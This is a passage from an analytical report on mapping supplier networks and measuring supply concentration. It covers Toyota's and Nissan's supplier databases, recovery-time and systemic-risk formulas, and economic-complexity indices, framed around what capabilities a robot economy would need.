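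In early 2012, about half of Toyota's 500-plus direct suppliers in Japan still did not want to reveal their sources. Instead, they promised changes that would let them resume production within two weeks of a disaster, which gave Toyota some assurance but no way to check it. The database's later growth suggests many of them changed their minds.

### From 1,500 sites to 60,000 suppliers

Published figures for the size of Toyota's network differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they count different things:

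| Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,500 sites | factories behind the direct suppliers that had disclosed their sources |
| 2012 | about 300 sites | those that were the only source of a part, for almost 1,000 parts in total |
| 2015 | 13,000 suppliers and 30,000 sites | firms and factories behind about 4,000 items, as far as tier 10 |
| 2019 | 400,000 entries | probably items at all tiers |
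| Fiscal 2025 | about 60,000 suppliers | the whole parts network in Japan, with repeats |

SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012) attributes the 2012 figures to Shinichi Sasaki, then Toyota's head of purchasing. Just Auto's account of another interview with Sasaki also gives 1,500 factories, but "some 200 primary suppliers" instead of more than 500. The 200 may be the number of suppliers that had answered, since it is not far from half of 500.

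SCDigest guessed that the 300 "at-risk" sites were those in earthquake zones. In the other interview, Sasaki described risk products as parts that factories elsewhere could not make because the parts need special processes. His definition is a better guide to what "at-risk" means, and it is more useful for the robot question because it concerns skills and equipment.

The increase from 1,500 to 30,000 sites in three years came from more suppliers answering and Toyota tracing their sources further up, not from twentyfold growth in the network. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan*, which relays a report in the Nikkei newspaper, calls the 4,000 items "essential" components, while Fujimoto describes the database as covering nearly all of Toyota's parts. The two descriptions are closer than they seem, because Toyota buys only 4,000 to 5,000 kinds of part directly.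 A car has some 30,000 parts, but most of them arrive inside larger items such as headlamps and seats.

Science & Technology Office Tokyo describes the 400,000 entries as parts suppliers. This is almost certainly a mistake, because that many suppliers would be more than a third of the roughly one million firms in the national network described earlier. Resilinc, which sells supply chain software, quotes a press report that the database covers some 400,000 items up to ten layers deep, which is more plausible. If those chains end in 4,000 bought items, each has about 100 entries behind it on average.

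Toyota's figure of 60,000 counts a firm again each time it appears in a different chain. The 13,000 firms of 2015 would have to appear between four and five times each, on average, to produce that total. Repeats may not explain the whole gap. An older academic count in *The Toyota Production System* came to as many as 47,000 suppliers, or 36,468 without double counting. That count included services, but the difference between 36,468 and 13,000 suggests that the 2015 database missed many firms.

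### Nissan's version

Nissan's database also lists suppliers at any tier in an affected area, the parts they make and the car models that need those parts, so managers can see within hours which assembly lines might stop. Nissan keeps a separate list of priority suppliers, whose factories are in places prone to strong earthquakes and whose parts would be hard to buy elsewhere. For risky parts it tries to hold enough stock to last until a replacement source is ready.

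The company also prepares for repairs by naming the members of its recovery teams in advance, revising the list every year, and holding an annual drill. Williams, relying on company spokespeople, reports that Nissan now sends these teams out much faster than in 2011.

During the chip shortage of 2021, Nissan's chief operating officer, Ashwani Gupta, said that many car companies had not managed their tier 3 and tier 4 suppliers rigorously. "We often don't know the risks down there," he told Bloomberg Businessweek. A company could therefore have a database of its suppliers without having assessed how likely each one was to fail.

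### Chains that narrow again

People in the car industry used to picture a carmaker's suppliers as a pyramid, with a few large firms near the top and many small ones at the base. Toyota's figures for fiscal 2025 seem to confirm this, with about 400 suppliers in tier 1, 10,000 in tier 2, 20,000 in tier 3, and 28,000 in tier 4 and beyond.

These figures include repeats, however, so they would form a pyramid even if every chain ended at the same factory. Like the lubricant in the robot joint, a chip plant is listed again for each chain it supplies, so a plant that supplies 50 chains adds 50 to Toyota's total. Counting each supplier only once can show that a tier is narrower than the one it supplies.

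The earthquake revealed several such places. Fujimoto calls these supply chains diamond-shaped because they widen and then narrow to one critical supplier. Besides the Renesas plant, the critical suppliers included a factory in Fukushima prefecture owned by the German company Merck. It was the only source of a pigment in pearl-effect car paint, which Merck sold to carmakers worldwide. Fujikura Rubber, with 1,333 employees, suddenly became well known because some Toyota cars needed its rubber parts.

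Fujimoto gives three reasons why supply narrows like this. Some parts fit only one customer's product, so there is too little demand for two makers. Others need equipment so expensive that one plant has to serve the whole market to pay for it. And small, valuable parts such as chips cost little to ship from one factory to customers everywhere.

Researchers had started mapping Toyota's network independently. In *The structure of the Toyota supply network*, Brintrup, Kito and colleagues (2011) assembled a large dataset of links between firms. They found many sideways links between suppliers, which a simple chain of tiers leaves out. Losing a random supplier would do little harm, but losing one of the most connected would do a lot. They also found that several suppliers usually offered similar types of product, especially within Toyota's supplier association, and argued that this made the network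 more resilient.

That conclusion seems to conflict with Toyota's list of almost 1,000 sole-source parts, probably because the two use different units of measurement. Two microcontroller makers offer the same type of product, but a control system written for one firm's chip will not run on the other's. Matsuo points out that carmakers also approve the particular production line that makes each chip, so even Renesas could not easily move production to another of its own plants. The redundancy that Brintrup and colleagues found is closer to a measure of which firms have roughly the right skills, while Toyota's list shows which firms can deliver the exact part at short notice.

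### Time to recover

Knowing that a part has one source does not show how much that matters. It depends on how long the source would be out of action and how long everyone else could manage without it. Fujimoto works out a deadline for a damaged supplier at tier $k$:

$$t_k \le T + \sum_{m=1}^{k} (I_m - L_m)$$

Here $t_k$ is the number of days the supplier can take to restart, and $T$ is the number of days within which the carmaker itself must restart. $I_m$ is how many days of stock the customer holds of the part from tier $m$, and $L_m$ is how many days it takes to make and deliver a new one.

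Suppose a carmaker will accept no stoppage. It holds two days' stock of control systems, which take three days to make. The maker of those systems holds 120 days' stock of chips, which take 60 days to make. The chip plant must then restart within $0 + (2 - 3) + (120 - 60) = 59$ days. After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas needed 82 days to resume partial production at its damaged plant, even with up to 2,500 people a day helping with repairs. A four-month stock would therefore have run out about three weeks too soon, although Renesas also moved some production to other plants.

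Ford took this further and estimated what each closure would cost. David Simchi-Levi of MIT and his colleagues developed the method with the company over three years. SCDigest mentions an early version, the Risk Exposure Index. For one part that goes into one model of car, the calculation is

$$\text{loss} = f \times \max\bigl(0,\; t\,(d - c) - s\bigr)$$

where $t$ is the *time to recover*, meaning the number of weeks until the supplier's site delivers normally again. In each week, $d$ cars need the part and other sites can supply enough for $c$ of them. Stock is enough for $s$ cars, and the carmaker loses $f$ in profit on every car it cannot build. Dividing $s$ by $d - c$ gives the *time to survive*, or how long production can continue before the part runs out.

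Two invented suppliers show how it works for a car that earns $2,000 in profit:

| | Valve maker | Seat maker |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the part, per car | $1 | $900 |
| Cars that need it each week | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weekly supply from other sites, in cars | 0 | 3,000 |
| Stock, in cars | 10,000 | 500 |
| Time to recover | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Time to survive | 2 weeks | under 2 days |
| Cars not built | 30,000 | 3,500 |
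| Lost profit | $60 million | $7 million |

Ford would spend 900 times as much on the seats, but the valve is the greater danger, and the formula does not include the price of the part. The full model repeats the calculation for thousands of sites. Several cars may need the same scarce part, so for each closure the model finds the production plan that loses the least profit. At Ford, many of the sites whose closure would do the most harm supplied cheap parts.

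The method requires an estimate of how long a closure would last, but not of how likely an earthquake or fire is. Suppliers estimate their own recovery times, which is a weakness because they have reason to understate them. Honest estimates can also be badly wrong. Renesas first expected to need six months to restart mass production but did it in three. A carmaker can calculate the time to survive mostly from its own records, so it makes sense to do that first and then question only the suppliers whose parts would run out quickly.

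### How the maps held up

On 18 June 2019 a strong earthquake hit Niigata prefecture. Toyota confirmed within half a day that its parts supply had suffered no damage, whereas checking for damage took two to three weeks in 2011. The search was fast, but this was a mild test because staff had no damaged supplier to find.

A second earthquake off Fukushima in February 2021 did cause damage. Toyota searched by address, listed the affected suppliers and checked them one by one, starting where the shaking was strongest. It told Williams that the effect on production was much smaller than in 2011, but that some of the suppliers it had located had not yet prepared their backup arrangements.

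The chip shortage of 2021 was a harder test, because it lasted months and affected every carmaker. Toyota had already used its list of about 1,500 at-risk parts to decide what to stockpile. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that it kept up to four months' stock of crucial components, and Barrett reports that it required some suppliers to hold up to six months' worth of chips. Toyota kept production largely on target until May. By then General Motors had cut production by 278,000 vehicles. Ford halved its output in the second quarter.

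Barrett's account appeared at the start of August 2021. Later that month, Toyota announced that it would cut its planned worldwide production for September by about 40 per cent, because COVID-19 had closed factories in South-East Asia and chips remained scarce. Its stock had kept production going for several months but could not make up for chips that were not being made. Nissan also had a supplier database but ran short much earlier, so Toyota's advantage probably came more from its stocks than from its map, though the map showed which parts to stock.

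The dispute over Nexperia in autumn 2025 also showed that a shortage of very cheap parts can stop a car factory. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, sells simple components such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company on 30 September, and on 4 October China barred Nexperia from exporting from its Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. Within weeks Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. China began granting exemptions in November.

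A map with every factory's address could have shown that these chips passed through Dongguan. Searching by address works well for earthquakes, but nothing in Dongguan had been damaged. A rule that flags special materials or methods might well have missed the chips, because other firms made similar components, but carmakers still had to test and approve the substitutes before using them. To warn of this kind of trouble, a tier map would need to record every stop on a part's route and which governments could block it.

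### How far other firms can see

Most companies know much less than Toyota. In a 2021 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, just under half of companies said they knew where their tier 1 suppliers were and what main risks those suppliers faced. Only 2 per cent said the same for tier 3 and beyond. McKinsey's 2024 survey found that companies' knowledge of their deeper tiers had worsened for the second year running.

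The companies assessed themselves, so even the low figures may be too high. Before the earthquake, Toyota would probably have ranked itself among the best informed. Sasaki admitted in 2012 that the company's belief that it had a grip on its supply chain had been "an illusion".

Carmakers in Europe are trying to share the work of mapping their suppliers. In March 2021 BMW and the software company SAP led the founding of Catena-X, a database of suppliers that any member can use, whereas only Toyota has access to RESCUE. Sharing would save suppliers from answering the same questions for each customer. But it would also make confidentiality a bigger problem, because a supplier that trusts one customer may not trust all of that customer's competitors.

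### What a tier map leaves out for robots

A robot maker could copy Toyota's procedure and get a far better list of its inputs than the HS or a language model could provide. Like a bill of materials, though, the list would omit the machines that make the parts. As a rough indication of the gap, Toyota has about 400 direct parts suppliers in Japan, but about 1,300 direct suppliers counting those of materials, equipment and other goods. Its figure of 60,000 starts from the parts suppliers alone. Equipment and dies account for a few per cent of Toyota's spending, although it could not make car bodies without them.

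The map also shows only current suppliers, not every firm that could do the work. In 1997 a fire destroyed a plant of Aisin Seiki, which made 80 to 90 per cent of Toyota's supply of several brake parts. It stopped 22 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines for three days, but normal operations resumed within six. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes how other suppliers organised themselves to make the missing part. Aisin sent them drawings and tools salvaged from the fire, and skilled machinists reproduced the part on their own equipment. A tier map drawn the day before would have shown one source, although dozens of workshops had the necessary skills.

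Matsuo explains that Renesas could not easily move chip production from one plant to another, even when both used the same size of wafer and the same basic technology. It had inherited the plants from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and each group had built up its own methods. When Renesas needed an outside manufacturer, it chose GlobalFoundries, which had taken over an old Hitachi plant that some Renesas engineers already knew.

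Fujimoto distinguishes such cases by how easily the information needed to make a part can move to another machine. This is easy for stamping and moulding, because the shape is in a die that workers can carry to another press. It is also fairly easy for computer-controlled machining, since the program can run on a similar machine. For high-performance chemicals and advanced chips, engineers have to adjust the recipe to each piece of equipment, which can take months.

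For an economy of robots, this difference matters more than the number of suppliers. Counting Toyota's almost 1,000 sole-source parts as 1,000 rare capabilities would give a brake valve the same weight as a microcontroller. As with product lists, a planner would first have to group the parts by production method, perhaps starting from Toyota's record of special methods for its risk items. Recovery times would help to rank the groups, but only as lower limits. At Renesas, experienced engineers needed three months to restore a process they already knew, and robots would also have to learn it.

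## Measuring how far supply rests on a few firms

Researchers use records of trade between firms to find the firms whose closure would do the most damage. Tax offices, credit bureaus and banks hold these records, which cover whole economies, while a carmaker can map only its own suppliers.

### Where the records come from

| Source | How it records a link | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added-tax returns (Ecuador, Hungary, Belgium) | Firms report the value of their sales to one another | Foreign trade and, in many countries, small transactions |
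| Credit bureaus (Tokyo Shoko Research in Japan) | Firms name their main suppliers and customers | The value of trade, and any partners beyond the 24 a firm may name on each side |
| Payment systems (Brazil, two Dutch banks) | Banks record transfers between firms | Each Dutch bank sees only payments between its own clients, and some transfers are loans |
| Company filings (Compustat, FactSet) | Companies listed in the United States must name customers that bring in 10 per cent or more of their revenue | Most private firms and smaller customers |

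In *Firm-level production networks*, Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026) compared these sources to find out which of their patterns are real. They used Ecuador in 2015 and Hungary in 2021 as benchmarks because neither country's tax data then had a meaningful minimum transaction size. The average firm has around 40 suppliers in such complete records, but fewer than three in some partial datasets.

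The average number of customers is also around 40, since every link has one seller and one buyer. But the firms with the most customers have tens of thousands, about ten times as many as the largest buyers have suppliers. An electricity company can sell to almost every firm in a country, while no firm needs anywhere near that many suppliers. Even among ordinary Hungarian firms, those with 10 per cent more customers had only about 6 per cent more suppliers.

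Hungary also shows how much further apart firms can appear when small transactions go unreported. Until 2018 its firms had to report only transactions above a limit equal to 83 per cent of the country's GDP per person. The government lowered the limit that year and removed it in 2020. The shortest route between two firms, ignoring the direction of supply, averaged 4.8 links in 2015, 4.1 in 2019 and 2.9 in 2021. Ecuador's figure was 2.8, so most of the change probably came from better records.

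Complete records exist only for fairly small economies. Bacilieri and colleagues found that the average number of partners grows roughly with the cube root of the number of firms. If that pattern also holds between countries, an economy with eight times as many firms would have about twice as many partners per firm.

### Counting suppliers and their shares

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of suppliers per product. It counts a firm with 1 per cent of the market the same as one with 90 per cent, so economists also use the *Herfindahl index*, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

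$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of supplier $i$. The index is 1 with a single supplier and $1/n$ with $n$ suppliers of equal size. Its inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index.

An invented economy has five firms. One makes grease and sells it to two bearing makers, which have sales of $8 million and $2 million. A large robot maker buys all its bearings from the large bearing maker, and a small robot maker buys all its bearings from the small one. Grease has one supplier and an index of 1. Bearings have two suppliers and an index of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, equivalent to about 1.5 suppliers of equal size.

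Both measures depend on what counts as one supplier. Ialongo, Bangma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale reconstruction of large supply networks*, point out that a "firm" in a dataset may be a plant, a legal entity or a whole group of companies. In Hungary's electricity market, for example, a few owners dominate but divide their business among many smaller companies, according to *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* (2023), so each company in the tax data has a much lower share than its owner.

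### What stops when one firm closes

The Herfindahl index describes one market at a time, so it misses the effects on firms further along the chain. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, proposed the *economic systemic risk index* (ESRI) to include them. It estimates the share of an economy's output that would be lost if one firm closed:

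$$\text{ESRI}_i = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}\,(1 - h_j)$$

In this formula, $s_j$ is firm $j$'s sales to other firms, and $h_j$ is the fraction of its output that remains after firm $i$ closes and the effects have spread.

As in the pandemic simulation described earlier, the loss spreads to both suppliers and customers. The effect on each customer depends on whether the input it loses is essential:

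$$x = \min\left[\min_k \frac{\Pi_k}{\alpha_k},\;\; \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_m \Pi_m\right]$$

Here $x$ is the customer's output, $\Pi_k$ is its supply of essential input $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the amount of that input it needs per unit of output. The second part covers non-essential inputs $\Pi_m$. The firm could still produce $\beta$ without any of them, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly output rises as they return. A firm that loses half of one essential input therefore loses half its output, even if it has plenty of everything else.

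Diem and colleagues also assume that customers can replace small suppliers more easily than large ones. If a supplier with 80 per cent of its market closes, a customer that bought everything from it loses 80 per cent of that input and finds the rest elsewhere. Applied to the invented economy, with every input essential and the robot makers' own customers left out, the method gives these results:

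| Firm that closes | Sales | Share of its market | Systemic risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grease maker | $1 million | 100% | 100% |
| Large bearing maker | $8 million | 80% | 56.8% |
| Small bearing maker | $2 million | 20% | 8.0% |
| Large robot maker | $60 million | 67% | 68.8% |
| Small robot maker | $29 million | 33% | 31.2% |

When the large bearing maker closes, the economy loses that firm's $8 million of bearings, 80 per cent of the large robot maker's output ($48 million) and 80 per cent of the grease ($0.8 million). That comes to $56.8 million out of $100 million. The grease maker accounts for only 1 per cent of sales, but all production stops without it. The result would be the same whether its grease was a secret formula or one that any chemist could easily make.

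### Thirty-two firms in Hungary

Diem and colleagues used Hungarian tax records for 2017 to calculate the index for 91,595 firms. Thirty-two of them, or 0.035 per cent, each had an index of about 23 per cent. Only 165 firms were above 1 per cent. The 32 were in industries including energy, chemicals, electronics, electrical equipment, vehicles and machinery repair, and their sizes differed by a factor of up to about 10,000.

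These firms have almost identical index values because about two-thirds of them supply one another with essential inputs, so if one closes, the others in that group do too. The rest, many of them small, supply that group and would have a low index if they sold to other customers.

Diem and colleagues say the 32 firms contribute 45 per cent of the country's systemic risk. That figure is a share of the sum of all the firms' indices. The sum is roughly 16 times the output of the whole network, because it counts the same lost output once for every firm that could cause the loss. The 45 per cent therefore does not mean that these firms would cause 45 per cent of the losses in a real crisis.

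The 23 per cent also depends on which inputs are assumed to be essential. Diem and colleagues assumed that makers of physical goods need every physical input but can do without services for a while. When they made every input essential for every firm, 66 firms had an index of about 42 per cent, and when they made no input essential, the high-risk group disappeared. Newer software for the index, which Devetak and Klimek (2026) describe in *ESRIcascade.jl*, can use an industry survey to classify inputs as essential or not. For instance, nails are essential to a carpenter, but cafeteria food is not essential to a factory.

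Missing links may have raised the Hungarian estimate. The 2017 data came from the period with the high reporting threshold, and Diem and colleagues dropped any link with fewer than two transactions. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026, *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*) used artificial networks to test the effect of such gaps, the largest with about 6.5 million American firms and 340 million links. Keeping only the major links overstated the risk from the most critical firms by a factor of ten or more. The links in these networks are estimated statistically, so the error may be a different size in Hungary, but its direction is a reason to treat the 23 per cent as an upper estimate.

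The same caution applies to Ecuador. In *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2024) found ten firms whose individual failure would cut the economy's output by 40 to 50 per cent. They had first removed every link worth less than $22,300, which left only 6 per cent of the links.

### Losses after the 2011 earthquake

The index comes from a simulation, but economists have used the 2011 earthquake in Japan to measure how real losses spread. Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used Tokyo Shoko Research's records to find firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it. Over the following year, sales grew 3.6 percentage points less at firms with a supplier in the area, and 2.9 points less at firms with a customer there, than at similar firms. Losses also reached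 suppliers' suppliers and customers' customers, but shrank with each step.

Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. This is a large effect, since the hardest-hit prefectures produce less than 5 per cent of Japan's output, but it is far smaller than the losses in the Hungarian simulations.

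Other estimates of the indirect losses are higher. Devetak and Klimek cite a simulation by Inoue and Todo in which firms that the disaster did not damage lost output worth 2.3 per cent of GDP, more than 100 times the direct losses. These direct losses are probably the production that damaged firms lost. Devetak and Klimek call them "physical", but damage to buildings, roads and equipment alone came to about 3 per cent of GDP.

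More links sometimes helped firms recover. Todo, Nakajima and Matous (2013), in *How Do Supply Chain Networks Affect the Resilience of Firms*, studied 902 manufacturers in the disaster area, half of which had restarted production within five days. Firms with more suppliers and customers outside the area restarted sooner, since they could replace damaged suppliers and get help from partners that had escaped damage. The systemic risk index covers only the early stage of such a crisis, when losses spread and no firm has found a new supplier.

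Where suppliers are located still matters in the car industry. Rolf and colleagues took their network of car suppliers from the early 2020s and simulated an earthquake with the same pattern as the 2011 earthquake. The simulated disruption reached 1,253 firms outside the earthquake region, including many around Tokyo, Toyota City and Osaka.

### Concentration by country

Analysts can also treat countries as suppliers, using their shares of world exports instead of firms' market shares. This needs only customs data, which nearly every country publishes. In *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains* (2020), the McKinsey Global Institute counted 180 traded products for which one country accounted for at least 70 per cent of exports.

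The European Commission used a stricter test in *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021), which examined about 5,200 products. A product counted as a dependency if it met three conditions:

- its imports from outside the EU had a Herfindahl index above 0.4
- more than half of all imports came from outside the EU
- those imports were worth more than the EU's exports of the product.

In the most sensitive industries, 137 products met all three criteria, and about half of these imports by value came from China. The Commission judged that only 34 of them might be hard to replace with either other foreign suppliers or European production.

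Country figures can hide concentration inside a product heading. Suppose three countries make equal amounts of chip-making machines, each makes a different kind, and no other country makes any. Each kind has an index of 1. If all three kinds share one heading, as many chip-making machines do in the HS, the heading has an index of 0.33 and looks fairly safe. Country figures can also overstate dependence on a few firms. A country can dominate exports of a product that hundreds of its factories make, in which case the closure of one factory hardly matters.

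### Rebuilding the chip industry's network

Where no records of trade between firms exist, researchers try to reconstruct the network from other data. Fessina and colleagues tested several methods on Ecuador, where they could compare the results with the real network. The best method used data on how much each firm buys from each industry and identified seven of the ten riskiest firms. Methods with less information overstated the risks. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) describes a national network built from phone contacts, in which 65 firms formed a high-risk group.

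These methods estimate which links are likely. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, instead looked for links that semiconductor firms had themselves announced. They started with 21,245 companies from a business database, of which 8,538 had their own websites, and collected archived pages from those sites for 2015 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the pages that mentioned other chip firms and recorded each relationship as supply, partnership or ownership.

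In a test on pages that people had labelled, 88 per cent of the pages the model marked as describing a relationship did describe one, and the model found 70 per cent of all such pages. The final network has just over 1,300 firms. Its links fell in number during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, and Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC increasingly lay on the shortest routes between other firms. The web archive contained no pages from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, so Köse and colleagues collected them separately. They might not have noticed if a less well-known firm had been missing.

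They also compared their supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 firms that appear in both, the websites gave 1,692 links and the database 3,031, but only 380 were in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same formula gives $1{,}692 \times 3{,}031 / 380$, or about 13,500 links among these firms. On that estimate, the websites list about one link in eight and the database fewer than one in four. The true total could be higher, because both sources probably over-represent well-known relationships.

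The network does not record products or the value of trade, so a link from the only firm that can build a particular machine looks the same as a link from a maker of plastic wafer boxes.

### Does a single source mean a difficult product?

To use these measures to find the capabilities that robots would struggle most to acquire, a planner would need to know why a product has only one source. One reason is rare know-how. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and its former rivals gave up trying to build them. Other products have one supplier for the reasons Fujimoto gave, such as very expensive equipment. A patent can also keep competitors out, but it publishes the method, so many firms may know how to make the product. Some buyers have never approved a second supplier.

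Firm-to-firm data seldom distinguish these cases. The systemic risk index uses market share as a stand-in for replaceability, so *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* describes a firm with nearly all the sales in its industry class as "virtually not replaceable". But after the Aisin fire, other workshops were able to make a part that had come almost entirely from one source. Firms in the same class can also be poor substitutes for one another, since they often buy very different inputs.

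A firm's index can also change much faster than its skills. Of the 32 firms in Hungary's high-risk group in 2016, 12 had left it by 2017 and another 12 had joined. Most of these firms had probably gained or lost a customer or market share, and their work is unlikely to have become harder or easier. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) explores reducing risk by rearranging who supplies whom while each firm keeps the inputs it needs. Any such reduction leaves every firm's know-how unchanged.

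Trade disputes provide a better test. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean electronics firms used. Japan supplied over 90 per cent of South Korea's imports of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for making chips, and of fluorinated polyimide, used in folding screens. It supplied about 44 per cent of imports of the third, hydrogen fluoride. Within two years, South Korea had cut its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride by more than 80 per cent. A South Korean firm had already built a plant for a similar polyimide film, but chipmakers still bought most of their advanced photoresist from Japan. The two materials with the most concentrated supply were therefore not equally hard to replace. Japan kept granting export licences, so firms were under less pressure to find substitutes than they would have been under a complete ban.

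Low concentration does not mean a product is easy to make. Thousands of workshops around the world make dies and moulds, so concentration in these products is low, but a toolmaker needs years of training. An economy without toolmakers would have to acquire their skills before it could make most metal and plastic parts.

Concentration is still useful for deciding what to investigate first. A planner could list the products that have only one supplier, then rank them by how long a newcomer would need to make each one. But the length of this list is a poor measure of how many capabilities an economy needs. Adding a thousand products with twenty suppliers each would not lengthen the list, but the robots would still have to learn to make them.

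## Inferring capabilities from what countries export

Economists in the field of *economic complexity*, which studies why some countries are richer than others, have tried to infer each country's capabilities, or what it knows how to do, from which countries export which products. Most of their methods only rank countries, but one model also estimates that there are between 65 and 80 capabilities in the whole world.

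Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, compare a country to a child with a bucket of Lego. The pieces are capabilities, and the models the child can build are products. Someone who sees only the models can still learn about the buckets. If only two children out of thirty can build a crane, the crane probably needs pieces that few children have.

### Deciding which exports count

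Large countries export more of almost everything, so raw export values say little about what a country is good at. Most researchers use a measure that the economist Béla Balassa proposed in 1965, *revealed comparative advantage* (RCA):

$$\text{RCA}_{cp} = \frac{x_{cp}\,/\sum_{p} x_{cp}}{\sum_{c} x_{cp}\,/\sum_{c,p} x_{cp}}$$

Here $x_{cp}$ is the value of country $c$'s exports of product $p$. The top line is the product's share of the country's exports, and the bottom line is its share of world exports. Take five invented countries that each export $100 million of goods:

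| Country | Bearings | Machine tools | Shirts | Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | $50m | 0 | 0 |
| B | $50m | $50m | 0 | 0 |
| C | $25m | $25m | $25m | $25m |
| D | 0 | 0 | $50m | $50m |
| E | 0 | 0 | $50m | $50m |

Each product accounts for $125 million of the $500 million total, or 25 per cent. Bearings are half of A's exports, so A has an RCA of 2 in bearings. C exports the same mix as the world, so its RCA is 1 in every product.

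Researchers usually say that a country exports a product competitively if its RCA in that product is at least 1. They record this in a grid, $M$, of countries (rows) and products (columns), with a 1 where this is true and a 0 elsewhere. The sum of a country's row is its *diversity*, and the sum of a product's column is its *ubiquity*. In the example, C has a diversity of 4, the other countries have 2, and every product has a ubiquity of 3.

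RCA describes what a country concentrates on exporting, which is only a rough guide to what it can make. If each product is weighted by its share of world trade, a country's RCA values always average 1, so no country can score above 1 in everything. A country's RCA in machinery can fall below 1 after it discovers oil, even if it exports as many machines as before.

Hausmann and Hidalgo found that fewer than ten countries tended to export bookbinding machinery or polyurethanes successfully, while most exported cotton underwear. Using diversity and ubiquity together can distinguish countries that look alike on one of the two measures. In the 2009 study, Malaysia and Pakistan each had an advantage in 104 products, but an average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products competitively, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's.

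Less diversified countries mostly export goods that many others also export, while diversified countries export those goods and rarer ones. Hausmann and Hidalgo tested whether this could be a coincidence by shuffling the grid 1,000 times while keeping every country's diversity and every product's ubiquity the same. The shuffled grids did not reproduce the pattern. Classical trade theory might instead lead one to expect rich and poor countries to specialise in separate sets of goods.

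### The Economic Complexity Index

The *Economic Complexity Index* (ECI) scores countries and products together. A country's score depends on the average score of the products it exports competitively, and a product's score depends on the average score of the countries that do so. Substituting one average into the other leaves an equation for countries alone:

$$\lambda\,\text{ECI}_c = \sum_{c'} \tilde{M}_{cc'}\,\text{ECI}_{c'}, \qquad \tilde{M}_{cc'} = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_p \frac{M_{cp}M_{c'p}}{k_p}$$

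Here $k_c$ is the country's diversity and $k_p$ is the product's ubiquity. $\tilde{M}_{cc'}$ measures how much two countries' exports overlap, with more weight on products that few countries export. A set of scores that keeps its proportions after this averaging is an *eigenvector* of the grid $\tilde{M}$, and $\lambda$ is the factor by which the averaging shrinks the scores.

In the example, A and B start with a score of 1, C with 0, and D and E with −1. Bearings and machine tools each score the average of 1, 1 and 0, which is 2/3. Shirts and timber each score −2/3. Averaging each country's product scores then gives 2/3 for A and B, 0 for C, and −2/3 for D and E. Each country's score is now two-thirds of its starting value, so the proportions are unchanged and these scores are the ECI.

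Giving every country the same score also satisfies the equation, with no shrinkage, but doesn't distinguish between countries. Researchers therefore use the eigenvector with the next largest $\lambda$, which is the pattern of differences that shrinks most slowly under repeated averaging.

The equation would also hold if D and E scored 1 and A and B scored −1, because reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another eigenvector. Researchers choose the sign using outside information, usually so that diversified countries tend to score higher. That doesn't help in the example, where both pairs have a diversity of 2. Deciding which pair should score higher requires knowing that machine tools are harder to make than shirts.

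The 2009 paper gave two kinds of evidence that this sort of averaging measures something real. Countries whose income was low for their complexity tended to grow faster over the next two decades. The paper also used American employment data to count the occupations involved in making each product, and found that countries with higher complexity exported products that needed more occupations on average. The occupation data directly check one type of capability, but using them this way assumes that other countries make each product with the same occupations as the United States.

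### The Fitness algorithm

Andrea Tacchella and colleagues proposed a rival method in 2012, the *Fitness* algorithm. It adds up the scores of a country's products instead of averaging them:

$$F_c = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p, \qquad Q_p = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}/F_c}$$

$F_c$ is the country's fitness and $Q_p$ is the product's complexity. The calculation starts every score at 1 and divides all the scores by their average after each round so that they do not grow without limit.

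The least fit exporter largely determines a product's complexity. If only a country with a fitness of 5 exports a product, the product scores 5. If a country with a fitness of 0.1 exports it too, the score falls to about 0.1, since a product that a poorly equipped country can make is unlikely to be difficult. A re-export from a poor country can therefore lower the score of a sophisticated product.

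The two methods disagree about the five countries:

| Country | Diversity | ECI | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (bearings, machine tools) | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| C (all four) | 4 | 0 | 1.67 |
| D and E (shirts, timber) | 2 | −1 | 0.83 |

C ranks first on Fitness because it exports the most products, and in the middle on the ECI because its exports are the average of everyone else's. Adding up across products, as Fitness does, seems closer to what matters for an economy that has to make most things itself. But Fitness scores are not counts of capabilities either, because dividing by the average in each round removes any natural unit.

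### Similarity or capability

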